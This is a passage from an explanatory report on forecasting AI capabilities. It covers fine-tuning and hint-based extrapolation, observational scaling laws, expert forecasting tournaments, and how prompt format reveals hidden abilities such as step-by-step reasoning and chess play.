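A second way to raise the small models' scores above the floor is to fine-tune them, which means continuing their training on examples of the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models begin to improve on a test at a higher pretraining loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, so the ability appears in weaker models. Fine-tuning on more examples moves the threshold to still weaker models.

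The forecaster can therefore measure the threshold for several amounts of fine-tuning and extrapolate to almost none. Snell and colleagues fitted two formulas together:

$$\text{threshold}(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C, \qquad \text{score} = A \cdot \max\big(\text{threshold}(D) - \text{loss},\ 0\big) + B$$

D is the number of fine-tuning examples. B is the score at the floor, and A is how quickly the score rises once the loss drops below the threshold. The constants k, α and C describe how the threshold changes with D.

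Suppose small models start to improve at a loss of 2.20 when fine-tuned on 3,200 examples, 2.10 on 400, and 2.00 on 50. Each eightfold cut in the examples lowers this threshold by 0.10. One more cut would lower it to 1.90 and leave about six examples, which would fit in an ordinary prompt. The developer can then use the scaling law for loss to work out how much compute a model needs to reach 1.90.

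Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used copies saved during training, because models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, even after fine-tuning. They fitted the formulas to the 3-billion-parameter copies and checked the forecast thresholds against the larger models. The four tests were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, in which a model judges whether sentences are grammatical. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true threshold, measured in loss.

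They then removed the later copies from the fit to see how early the forecast would have worked. On MMLU, the ability appeared at 4.3 times the compute used to train the last copy the forecast needed. The figure was 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

These leads depend on a generous criterion that counts any error below 0.1 as a success. Under the corrected scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens would need about six times the compute to lower its loss by 0.1. A forecast that barely counted as successful could therefore misjudge the required compute by more than the whole lead. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1, but developers should not treat "four times ahead" as a precise warning.

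The three Llama 2 models solved less than 0.2 per cent of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, on their first attempt. After fine-tuning all three, Snell and colleagues forecast that a Llama 2 model would start to solve these problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can yet check this forecast, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

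It is unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change inside the network that further pretraining would have produced, or it may bring out an ability that the small model already has. Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to work less well for AI agents, whose tasks combine many skills.

### Giving the models hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues leave the small models unchanged and make the test easier. They take a worked solution to each problem and turn it into hints of adjustable strength H, where H = 0 is the original test. They use three kinds of hint:

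- **Truncation.** The prompt includes the first part of the solution. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30 per cent.
- **Masking.** The prompt includes the whole solution with randomly chosen words blanked out. At H = 0.3, 30 per cent of the words remain.
- **Logit mixing.** A stronger model, the teacher, helps to choose each token. Before a language model assigns probabilities, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. The researchers multiply the teacher's logits by H and add them to the small model's, so a larger H gives the teacher more influence.

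For truncation and masking on AIME, an AI model rewrote each solution to stop before the final answer, so that the small models could not copy it.

As H rises, scores rise smoothly, even for models that score almost zero without help. Van Adrichem and colleagues fit one formula to all the models and hint levels together:

$$\text{score} = \max\big(F,\ L + (A-L)\,\sigma(b_1 C + b_2 H + b_3)\big)$$

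- C is the scale of the model, either the logarithm (base 10) of its training compute or that of its parameter count.
- H is the strength of the hint.
- b₁ and b₂ are the effects of scale and hints on the number inside the brackets, and b₃ fixes where the curve begins to rise.
- σ is the S-shaped function from the direct and two-step forecasts.
- L and A are the lower and upper levels of the S-curve. A can be below 100 per cent, and L here has nothing to do with loss.
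- F is a floor. The score stays at F until the S-curve rises above it.

To make a forecast, they fit the constants to the small models and then set C to the scale of the large model and H to zero. In the following invented example, b₁ = 2, b₂ = 6, b₃ = −46, A = 100 per cent, and L and F are zero.

| Training compute | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8% | 27% | 88% |
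| 10²³ FLOP | 50% (forecast) | | |

The two small models are hard to tell apart without hints, but their scores are far apart with them. The forecaster can then calculate that a tenfold increase in compute adds 2 inside the brackets and a full hint adds 6, so a full hint has the same effect as three tenfold increases in compute. The 10²⁰ FLOP model scores 50 per cent with a full hint, so a model with a thousand times the compute should score 50 per cent without one.

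This method works only if hints and scale trade off at a constant rate. In the real data, lines of equal score were roughly straight and parallel, but for masking on the Delphi models they bent near the floor, where straightness matters most for forecasting.

Truncation and masking had a further problem on Delphi, because models trained with less than 10²² FLOP were too weak to use the solution. Even when they saw all of it, they scored at most 12 per cent under truncation. The researchers therefore used logit mixing, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher and the worked solution in the teacher's prompt. Using models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the GSM8K score of the 10²³ FLOP model to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9 per cent, while the ordinary S-curve was off by 13 points.

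Much of this accuracy came from repeating the small training runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra Delphi models with new random seeds and averaged the scores at each scale. Over nine choices of which models to include in the fit, the average error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when they used only the original seed at each scale. This fits the evidence that luck matters near a threshold. For example, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that abilities appear abruptly, and at random points in training, when a model learns the attention patterns a task needs. Even if a developer repeats the small runs, a single large run may still be lucky or unlucky.

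The team also tried the method on four families of post-trained models, using AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Across these and Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary S-curve. In the Qwen2.5 case, averaging the truncation and masking forecasts from the same two small models gave an error of 3.0 points instead of 88.

The ordinary S-curve is sometimes a very weak baseline. For Qwen2.5, always predicting zero would have missed by only 12 points. Errors of 3 or 4 points are also large when the true score is 12 per cent, although forecasts that close still show that the large model will score well above zero.

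Some hints are useless for forecasting. Suppose the researcher gives the model the right answers to half of the questions. Every model that scores zero on the original test will score 50 per cent, whether it is close to solving the problems or far from it. Van Adrichem and colleagues proved that a hint can't improve the best possible forecast if its effect depends only on the model's original score. A useful hint has to help a nearly capable model more than an incapable one.

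Logit mixing can make smaller models score higher than larger ones, as happened with some Qwen2.5 models on AIME at intermediate hint levels. The smaller models were less confident in their own predictions, so the teacher's logits determined more of the tokens at the same H. Rescaling the logits largely fixed this and reduced the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the team chose this correction after seeing the problem.

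They also tried treating extra attempts as a kind of hint, counting each doubling of attempts as one level. This generally beat the ordinary S-curve but did worse than the combined truncation and masking forecasts. The comparison suggests that worked solutions add information that repeated sampling doesn't, at least with the number of attempts the researchers could run.

### Taking over from a stronger agent

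Coding agents have a different noise floor. To fix a fault in a large program, an agent must read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. A base model (one that has had pretraining but no post-training) usually fails because it can't operate the tools. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software faults and checks each repair by running tests. Five scored zero, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose post-trained version scores 80.6 per cent. The sixth, a Qwen3.5 model, scored 20.2 per cent. That score is misleading because it ranks the model first of the six, but its post-trained version ranks fourth.

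The team at NVIDIA got round this by starting each base model near the end of a task. They recorded successful runs by strong agents and replayed them, running the tests after changes to the code to find the first change that made the program pass. They call this the decisive step. The base model sees everything that happened before it, and the researchers measure one of three things:

- how much probability the model gives to the strong agent's decisive action, in bits per byte;
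- how often it picks that action from four options, when the other three fail the tests;
- how often it completes the repair itself in at least one of K attempts.

They used rank correlation to compare the results for ten base models with the scores of the post-trained versions. Rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The recorded runs came from DeepSWE, a separate set of coding tasks.

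| Test of the base model | Rank correlation with post-trained score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Probability of the decisive action | 0.96 |
| Choice among four actions | 0.87 |
| Completing the repair, 32 attempts | 0.95 |
| RepoBench (completing code within a large program) | 0.83 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.09 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | −0.39 |

HumanEval, the test on which OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance, was misleading for ranking these models as future agents. This may be partly because current base models all do well on short programs, so their scores differ little. On MBPP, the base models' scores ranged only from 67 to 86 per cent, while the post-trained models' scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 39 to 81 per cent.

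Ten models are too few to establish the smaller differences in the table. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent interval for a correlation of 0.87 runs from about 0.5 to 0.97, which includes RepoBench's 0.83. Singling out the decisive step may also matter less than it seems, because averaging the probability over every step of the strong agent's run already gave a correlation of 0.92.

The post-trained models came from several companies with different methods, so Yu and colleagues also gave three base models identical post-training. All three measures agreed with the resulting order of the models when based on recorded runs from one set of tasks, but agreed less consistently when based on runs from other sets.

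These measures rank existing models and don't predict a larger model's score. But they do address a problem that the other three methods mostly don't, which is that post-training can raise a model's score from zero to 80 per cent without making the model larger. In principle, a developer could apply the measures to a series of increasingly large models and extrapolate the results, but Yu and colleagues did not try this.

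### What the forecaster must already have

All of these methods need a specified task and a way to grade attempts at it. PassUntil needs an automatic check, fine-tuning needs training examples, hinting needs worked solutions, and the agent measures need successful runs by a stronger system. Van Adrichem and colleagues took their AIME solutions from frontier models that could already solve the problems. If no AI system can do a task yet, people would have to write the solutions. The same researchers expect it to become harder to build tests that have reliable solutions and are still difficult for the best models. For a dangerous ability such as breaking into computer networks, the training examples or solutions would themselves be sensitive, and fine-tuning would deliberately make small models better at it.

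The three methods that extrapolate to larger models also assume that the training recipe stays the same. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the second version began to improve at a higher loss than the first, even when they measured both losses on the same web text. A threshold from the first version would therefore have been wrong for the second. Lourie and colleagues found that poorly tuned small models can also lead to misleading forecasts.

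Most of the evidence comes from held-out tests, in which researchers can adjust a method after seeing where it fails, as happened with logit mixing on Qwen2.5. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, is a rare exception. It reports pre-registered forecasts of when very small transformers would learn induction during training. Induction here means recognizing a sequence that occurred earlier and continuing it the same way. Earlier research had shown that a simpler mechanism, which looks back at the previous token, forms before induction.

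Howe's rule, fixed in advance, was that induction should appear between 825 and 1,125 training steps after the simpler mechanism reached a set strength. All ten forecasts were correct on new runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and nine out of ten were correct on runs with a different artificial language.

The rule then failed in two ways. Howe designed ten runs in a language where induction could not develop but looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten. Requiring an early behavioural sign of induction as well removed the false alarms. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay, so the fixed interval of steps no longer held. Howe replaced it with a proportional rule, which forecast all five runs correctly in another pre-registered test. Howe's work is a good model for testing forecasts, but it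 concerns timing within a single training run, for an ability whose precursor researchers already understood.

Researchers can apply these methods only to abilities that someone has already named. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of language models acting as simple recommendation systems. This ability would have been easy to study with hints or fine-tuning, but only after someone had thought to write a recommendation test.

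## Forecasts from released models and from expert panels

Most people outside the large laboratories cannot afford to train a model ladder, but they can study the test scores of released models or ask informed people what scores to expect.

### Predicting hard tests from easy ones

Models from different developers don't share one scaling curve, because training text and design affect how much a model gains from its compute. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed a way around this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight common tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. They applied principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted averages of the scores that reproduce most of the differences between models.

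One such average accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the differences, and three accounted for about 97 per cent. In other words, a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others. Ruan and colleagues interpret the main factor as general ability and the other two as reasoning and programming. With only the main factor, their forecasting method looks like this:

$$\text{ability} = \theta_f \log_{10} C + \nu_f, \qquad \text{score on a harder task} = \sigma(\beta \times \text{ability} + \alpha)$$

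C is training compute, and σ is the S-shaped function from the two-step forecasts. The constants θ and ν depend on the model family f, while β and α depend on the task. Families therefore differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. For example, ten times more compute raised the main factor by 0.52 in the Llama-2 family but by only 0.17 in the older Pythia family. Because β and α are the same for every family, a researcher can fit them to dozens of models at once instead of the three to five in a single family.

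To test the curves, the team usually fitted them to 47 weaker models, none trained with more compute than the smallest Llama-2, and predicted the scores of 30 stronger, held-out models. They chose four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. The table converts the squared prediction errors into typical errors in percentage points.

| Task | Typical error, forecast from ability | Typical error, forecast from compute |
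|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 | 11 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 35 |

For the two arithmetic tasks, the researchers cut the compute limit to a quarter of its usual level because too many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. On unscrambling words, their curve predicts a score of 9 per cent for a Llama-2 model at the usual limit and over 40 per cent for one with ten times the compute.

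Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them about four months later on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The formulas still worked well, which is good evidence that the team had not simply tuned them to the older models.

The researchers predicted a large model's performance on a hard task from that model's own scores on the easy tests, so the model had to be trained already. A developer planning a new model would have to forecast its ability from compute, using the few models in its own family, and would face the same difficulties as with any model ladder. Ruan and colleagues accept that their method suits questions about finished models better than questions about pretraining.

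The method is more useful when a model exists but the hard test is expensive to run, as with agent tests. From weaker models, the team predicted the results of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, to within about 1.5 percentage points. On AgentBoard, another collection, the error for GPT-4 was about 6 points. HumanEval carried the most weight in both forecasts. That relationship may not have lasted, because among the ten base models that Yu and colleagues studied, those with higher HumanEval scores tended to become slightly worse coding agents.

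### Filling gaps in the record

A forecaster can also have a machine-learning system learn the formula. For *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye, Fu and colleagues gathered 56,143 results from BIG-bench, covering 313 tasks and 51 models from six families. They trained a small neural network to predict each score from the model's family, its number of parameters, the task, and the number of solved examples in the prompt.

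When they hid a random selection of the records, the network predicted them with a typical error of less than 5 points and explained over 95 per cent of the variation in scores. It explained 94 per cent of the variation on the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. One of the five most predictable tasks was a form of modified arithmetic known for sudden jumps in scores.

This was partly because the hidden records had close neighbours in the training data. If those data include a model's results on a task with one example and with three, the result with two is easy to predict. Ye and colleagues therefore set a harder test, in which they chose some model families and some tasks and hid every result for those families on those tasks. The network then explained 86 per cent of the variation. If the scores were equally spread out in both tests, the typical error would have risen from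 5 points to about 8.

Even in the harder version, the network's training data included the hidden families' results on other tasks and other families' results on the hidden tasks. If GPT-3 and PaLM both start to solve a kind of sum at around 10 billion parameters, the network can reasonably predict that Gopher will do so at a similar size. But when the first family shows an ability, the network has no earlier record of that jump to learn from. Ye and colleagues say they mainly tested interpolation, and that predicting larger models is a separate and important problem. They also found that larger models tended to be harder to predict, and that the network sometimes forecast jumps that never happened.

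Filling gaps can still help a developer choose which tests to run on a new model when there isn't time for all of them. In this study, eight well-chosen tasks were as informative about the rest of BIG-bench as the 24 tasks of BIG-bench Hard, a popular selection of difficult ones. But filling gaps is a poor substitute for foresight because it can't give the first warning of a new capability.

### The best score for a given amount of compute

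Someone budgeting for a training run may care less about the typical model than about how good the best models of that size become. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this from about 5,000 models on a public leaderboard and 2,400 more that they tested themselves. Many of these are versions of the same base model that different people had post-trained in different ways. For each test, they fitted a boundary that should have 98 per cent of the models at or below it:

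$$\text{boundary} = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + b\log_{10} C)$$

C is the compute used to pretrain the base model, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The fitting procedure places the curve at the 98th percentile by penalising a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as a model equally far below it. The researchers chose this percentile over the maximum because every family had outliers. Their estimates for 10²⁴ FLOP are as follows.

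| Test | Content | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | 82.8% | Some |
| BBH | BIG-bench Hard | 70.0% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 56.3% | Little |
| MATH level 5 | The hardest problems in a set from mathematics competitions | 53.9% | Steady rise |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Little |
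| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42.4% | Little |

The last column comes from a test of whether the boundary holds for later models. Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a boundary to each of the first three, and checked it against the models from the next period. On the four stable tests, the share of new models at or below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent, but on MATH level 5 too many new models scored above the boundary.

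An error of 2 points is large relative to the 2 per cent of models that should be above the boundary. If 4 per cent are above it, twice as many models as expected have beaten the forecast. The error also doesn't measure how far above the boundary those models are. Across all six tests, a flat line that took no account of compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The S-curve also did about a fifth better on the fitting penalty, which does count distance. Knowing the compute therefore improves the forecast, but not by a huge amount.

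In this test, the researchers compared new models with the boundary only at amounts of compute that both periods covered, to avoid extrapolating. The result is therefore evidence about whether models with familiar amounts of compute keep improving, but not about a model trained with ten times more compute than any on the leaderboard, which is the case that most concerns a developer at the frontier. The later periods used to check the boundaries also lasted only three months each. In a further check on models released up to March 2026, the old boundaries still lay above the best scores on most tests, with MATH level 5 again the main exception.

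The boundary for mathematics probably moved because post-training improved. C counts only pretraining compute, so a better reinforcement learning method can raise a model's score without changing C. The size of this effect depends on the test. Base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly requires knowledge, but far below it on MATH level 5 and IFEval. A forecaster who extended a curve through base models' scores on those two tests would badly underestimate what the models could do after post-training.

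Such a forecast can go out of date quickly, as a separate fit by model size shows. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH level 5 between the start and end of the data, and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Newer models of a given size have often been trained on more text, which probably explains part of both increases. But a 13-billion-parameter model needs about 13 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the boundary of 53.9 per cent for mathematics at that level of compute is probably far too low for models built in 2026.

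Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for new models that exceed the boundary too often, as a sign that methods have changed and the curve needs refitting. This would be useful to anyone tracking the field, but it can detect a change only after the stronger models exist.

### A forecast for coding agents

A 2025 study combined these ideas to forecast the performance of agents, comparing six methods. The simplest predicted a model's score on an agent test directly from its compute or release date. Others first predicted an intermediate measure, either the main factor from an analysis like Ruan and colleagues' or an Elo rating, which ranks models by how often people prefer their answers to a rival's. Using release dates allows forecasts of models whose compute is secret, but it assumes that developers will keep improving their models at the same pace.

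The researchers made two forecasts for early 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults. They expected general-purpose agents with little elicitation to score 55 per cent, and agents whose builders had worked hard to get the best out of the model to score 85 per cent. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The higher forecast was about 4 points too high, which is a good result for a prediction made about a year ahead. The record score doesn't test the lower forecast, which was for agents with much less elicitation.

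The 30-point gap between the two forecasts is more informative than the 4-point error. The researchers expected the effort put into an agent to matter about as much as a year or more of better models. A forecast of the score therefore omits a major factor if it doesn't specify how hard people will try to raise it.

### Experts before 2025

Human forecasters can consider information that a curve leaves out, such as rumours of a new training method, but their early predictions of AI test results were poor. Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in 2021 in which forecasters greatly underestimated how well models would do a year later on the full MATH set of competition problems.

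The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, some of them experts in a relevant field and others "superforecasters" with excellent records on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probability that each group gave to what later happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
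| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One surprise at 9 per cent proves little, since such outcomes should happen about once in eleven tries. Four together are harder to attribute to chance. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. The true chance was much higher, because a single burst of progress would raise all the scores. But both groups clearly expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, expected the slowest.

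Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The no-change rule benefited from the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, so it would have been a poor guide to AI tests. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but the institute found no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

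### The survey of forecasts for 2025

For a one-year forecast, AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked readers to predict the best scores on five tests at the end of 2025, and 421 people responded. The tests included RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches a strong human solution; Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions; OSWorld, which tests ordinary computer use; and FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems.

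| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI concludes that the median forecast was mostly right, and it was much better than the forecasts from 2022. On the four tests scored as percentages, the median forecast missed by about 10 percentage points on average. It was too high on SWE-bench Verified, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and almost exact on FrontierMath.

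The FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The announcement raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent, which is why the table includes second figures. Of the 413 forecasters on the leaderboard in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 answered after it. Two-thirds of them could therefore have known that most of the rise from 2 to 40 per cent had already happened.

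Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, had to answer without that information. In a review on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that her forecasts were too high on nearly every test except FrontierMath, where o3 exceeded her forecast about a week after she registered it.

The written explanations help explain the other errors. Many respondents thought that laboratories would be reluctant to publish high scores on Cybench, because a model that can win hacking competitions attracts scrutiny. They were forecasting what companies would disclose as well as what models could do, and they seem to have got the disclosure wrong. Others made simpler mistakes, such as predicting an average score on RE-Bench above the estimated maximum of 1.82.

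The outcomes are also imperfect. The final RE-Bench score comes from five of the seven problems, and the best models of late 2025 may not have attempted them. The Cybench score is 32 correct answers out of 39, so each task is worth about 2.6 percentage points.

The respondents were also an unusual group. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. People who expect fast progress will look like good forecasters in a year of fast progress, although respondents who expected this milestone later did about as well on the questions as those who expected it sooner. Respondents' beliefs about the long-term future of AI therefore don't seem to have reliably predicted how accurate their forecasts of the next year's scores would be.

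### The panel's forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, it asked for forecasts of the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

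A reader commenting under that post cautioned that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, a score of 33 per cent is compatible with a true success rate from about 15 to 58 per cent.

The question was also about the best score by any model, so luck can raise the result. A model that can solve a fifth of such problems has about a 16 per cent chance of getting at least five right out of 15. If five equally good models each took a separate set of 15, there would be about a 59 per cent chance that at least one of them would get five or more right. Forecasters who consider only how good the models will be, and not how many attempts will count, will tend to guess too low. The experts' forecast for 2030 was still much too low for the question they were given, because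 the institute says that the final result can't now fall below 33 per cent.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a skilled person would take over each of its software tasks, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. This 80 per cent time horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these medians:

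| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which the horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This was already above the public's median forecast for the whole year. With more than seven months left, a further rise of about 13 per cent would also exceed the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts. The panel has therefore very likely underestimated progress on this question, as it did before.

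The experts' two answers are also consistent only if progress slows sharply after 2026. A rise in the horizon from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert chose 2030. Medians of separate questions need not describe any one person's view, but it would be worth asking the panel about this pattern, since expecting a slowdown that doesn't come could lead experts to underestimate scores.

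### When the question stops working

AI models can improve beyond what a test can measure before a forecast based on that test comes due. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that METR's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours. The next month, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra decided that her forecast was much too low, as she recounts in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if a time horizon that long could be measured.

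Measuring the time horizon may be harder than forecasting it. METR had only 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95 per cent interval around METR's 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so forecasts of 24 and 60 hours could both seem correct. Cotra also doubts that time horizons still work for projects lasting weeks, because people can often divide those into shorter tasks and share them out.

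Some forecasters have predicted dangers instead of scores. The survey for 2025 included OpenAI's own risk ratings, and the median respondent gave a 30 per cent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which it did. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give much help to people without expert training. Respondents also forecast the rating for persuasion, but those forecasts cannot be checked because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

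These questions are broader than a test score, but someone still had to identify the danger before asking about it. The statistical methods have the same limit, because they need scores on a task before they can fit a curve.

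## Abilities that appear only with certain inputs

Developers can test a finished model directly, but a test measures only what the model does with the inputs it receives. The same question can reach a language model as a bare sentence, as part of an exam paper, or after a page of solved examples. A person would recognise the question each time, but the model receives a different string of tokens in each case, and the probability it gives to the right answer may differ greatly between them.

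A score therefore belongs to a model together with an input format. If f is a format, which turns each question q in a test into an input, then

$$\text{score}(f) = \text{average over all } q \text{ of } P(\text{right answer} \mid f(q))$$

The model has the ability if its score meets the required standard for at least one input format f that doesn't give away the answer. Researchers can try only a few of the countless possible formats, so a low score may only mean they chose the wrong one. An ability that nobody predicted before training can therefore also go unnoticed afterwards, sometimes for years.

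### The wording of the prompt

The best-known example is the sentence "Let's think step by step". In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested its effect on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, the model got 17.7 per cent right when the prompt asked for the answer straight away and 78.7 per cent when the researchers began its reply with that sentence. On GSM8K, the same change raised the score from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent.

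The sentence works because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. For example, suppose a baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 30. If the model has to give only the number left over, it must produce 18 without writing any intermediate steps. If it writes out the working, it can first produce 48, then subtract 30 from a number already in the text. The added sentence contains no arithmetic, but it makes the model more likely to write out the working than to give only the answer.

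Small differences in wording had large effects on MultiArith:

| Words at the start of the reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Nothing added | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |

Some apparent gains came from the form of the answer and had little to do with reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each draw on several facts, the sentence seemed to raise the score from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent. But the score without the sentence rose to 54.3 per cent when the researchers changed only the phrase that asked for the final answer. Since guessing would score about 50 per cent, the sentence probably did little except make the model answer in a form that the marking program could read.

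The prompt also changed the scaling curve. Scores on the arithmetic tests with bare questions stayed almost flat as models grew, but with the added sentence they rose steeply in the larger models. A developer who extrapolated from the flat scores would have missed an ability that the largest model already had. Trying the sentence on small models first would not have helped, because it did not improve their scores.

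The original GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, also improved greatly with the sentence, so this ability went largely unmeasured for about two years. Kojima and colleagues note that Reynolds and McDonell used a similar sentence on a simple arithmetic problem in 2021 but did not measure its effect across a range of tests.

In 2023, hobbyists found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text instead of holding a conversation, could play chess roughly as well as a good club player. The prompt had to look like the record of a game in standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", so that the model only needed to write the next move. OpenAI's chat models of the time played far worse in conversation and often attempted illegal moves. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the chat models had also had different post-training. But testing only the chat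 models would have led people to badly underestimate how well this generation of models could play chess.

### Mazes in a video generator

Google built Veo 3 to make short videos from a text description and, optionally, a first frame. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it on visual problems. They gave it a picture of the problem as the first frame, along with an instruction, and checked whether the eight-second video showed a solution. For a maze, they instructed it to show a red circle sliding along the white path and stopping on a green circle.

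The team, all at Google DeepMind, generated 18,384 videos. They judged performance by eye on 62 tasks, with twelve attempts at each, and measured it more systematically on seven. Google had not trained Veo 3 specifically for the tasks, which included outlining objects, removing backgrounds and completing symmetrical patterns.

On 5×5 grid mazes, Veo 3 produced at least one correct solution in ten attempts 78 per cent of the time. Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months earlier, did so 14 per cent of the time. If all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent, these figures would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 14 per cent for Veo 3 and 1.5 per cent for Veo 2.

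The prompt again made a large difference. When Veo 3 had to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best prompt beat the worst by 40 percentage points on recognisable shapes and by 64 points on random patterns. Veo 3 also separated objects from their background better when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one.

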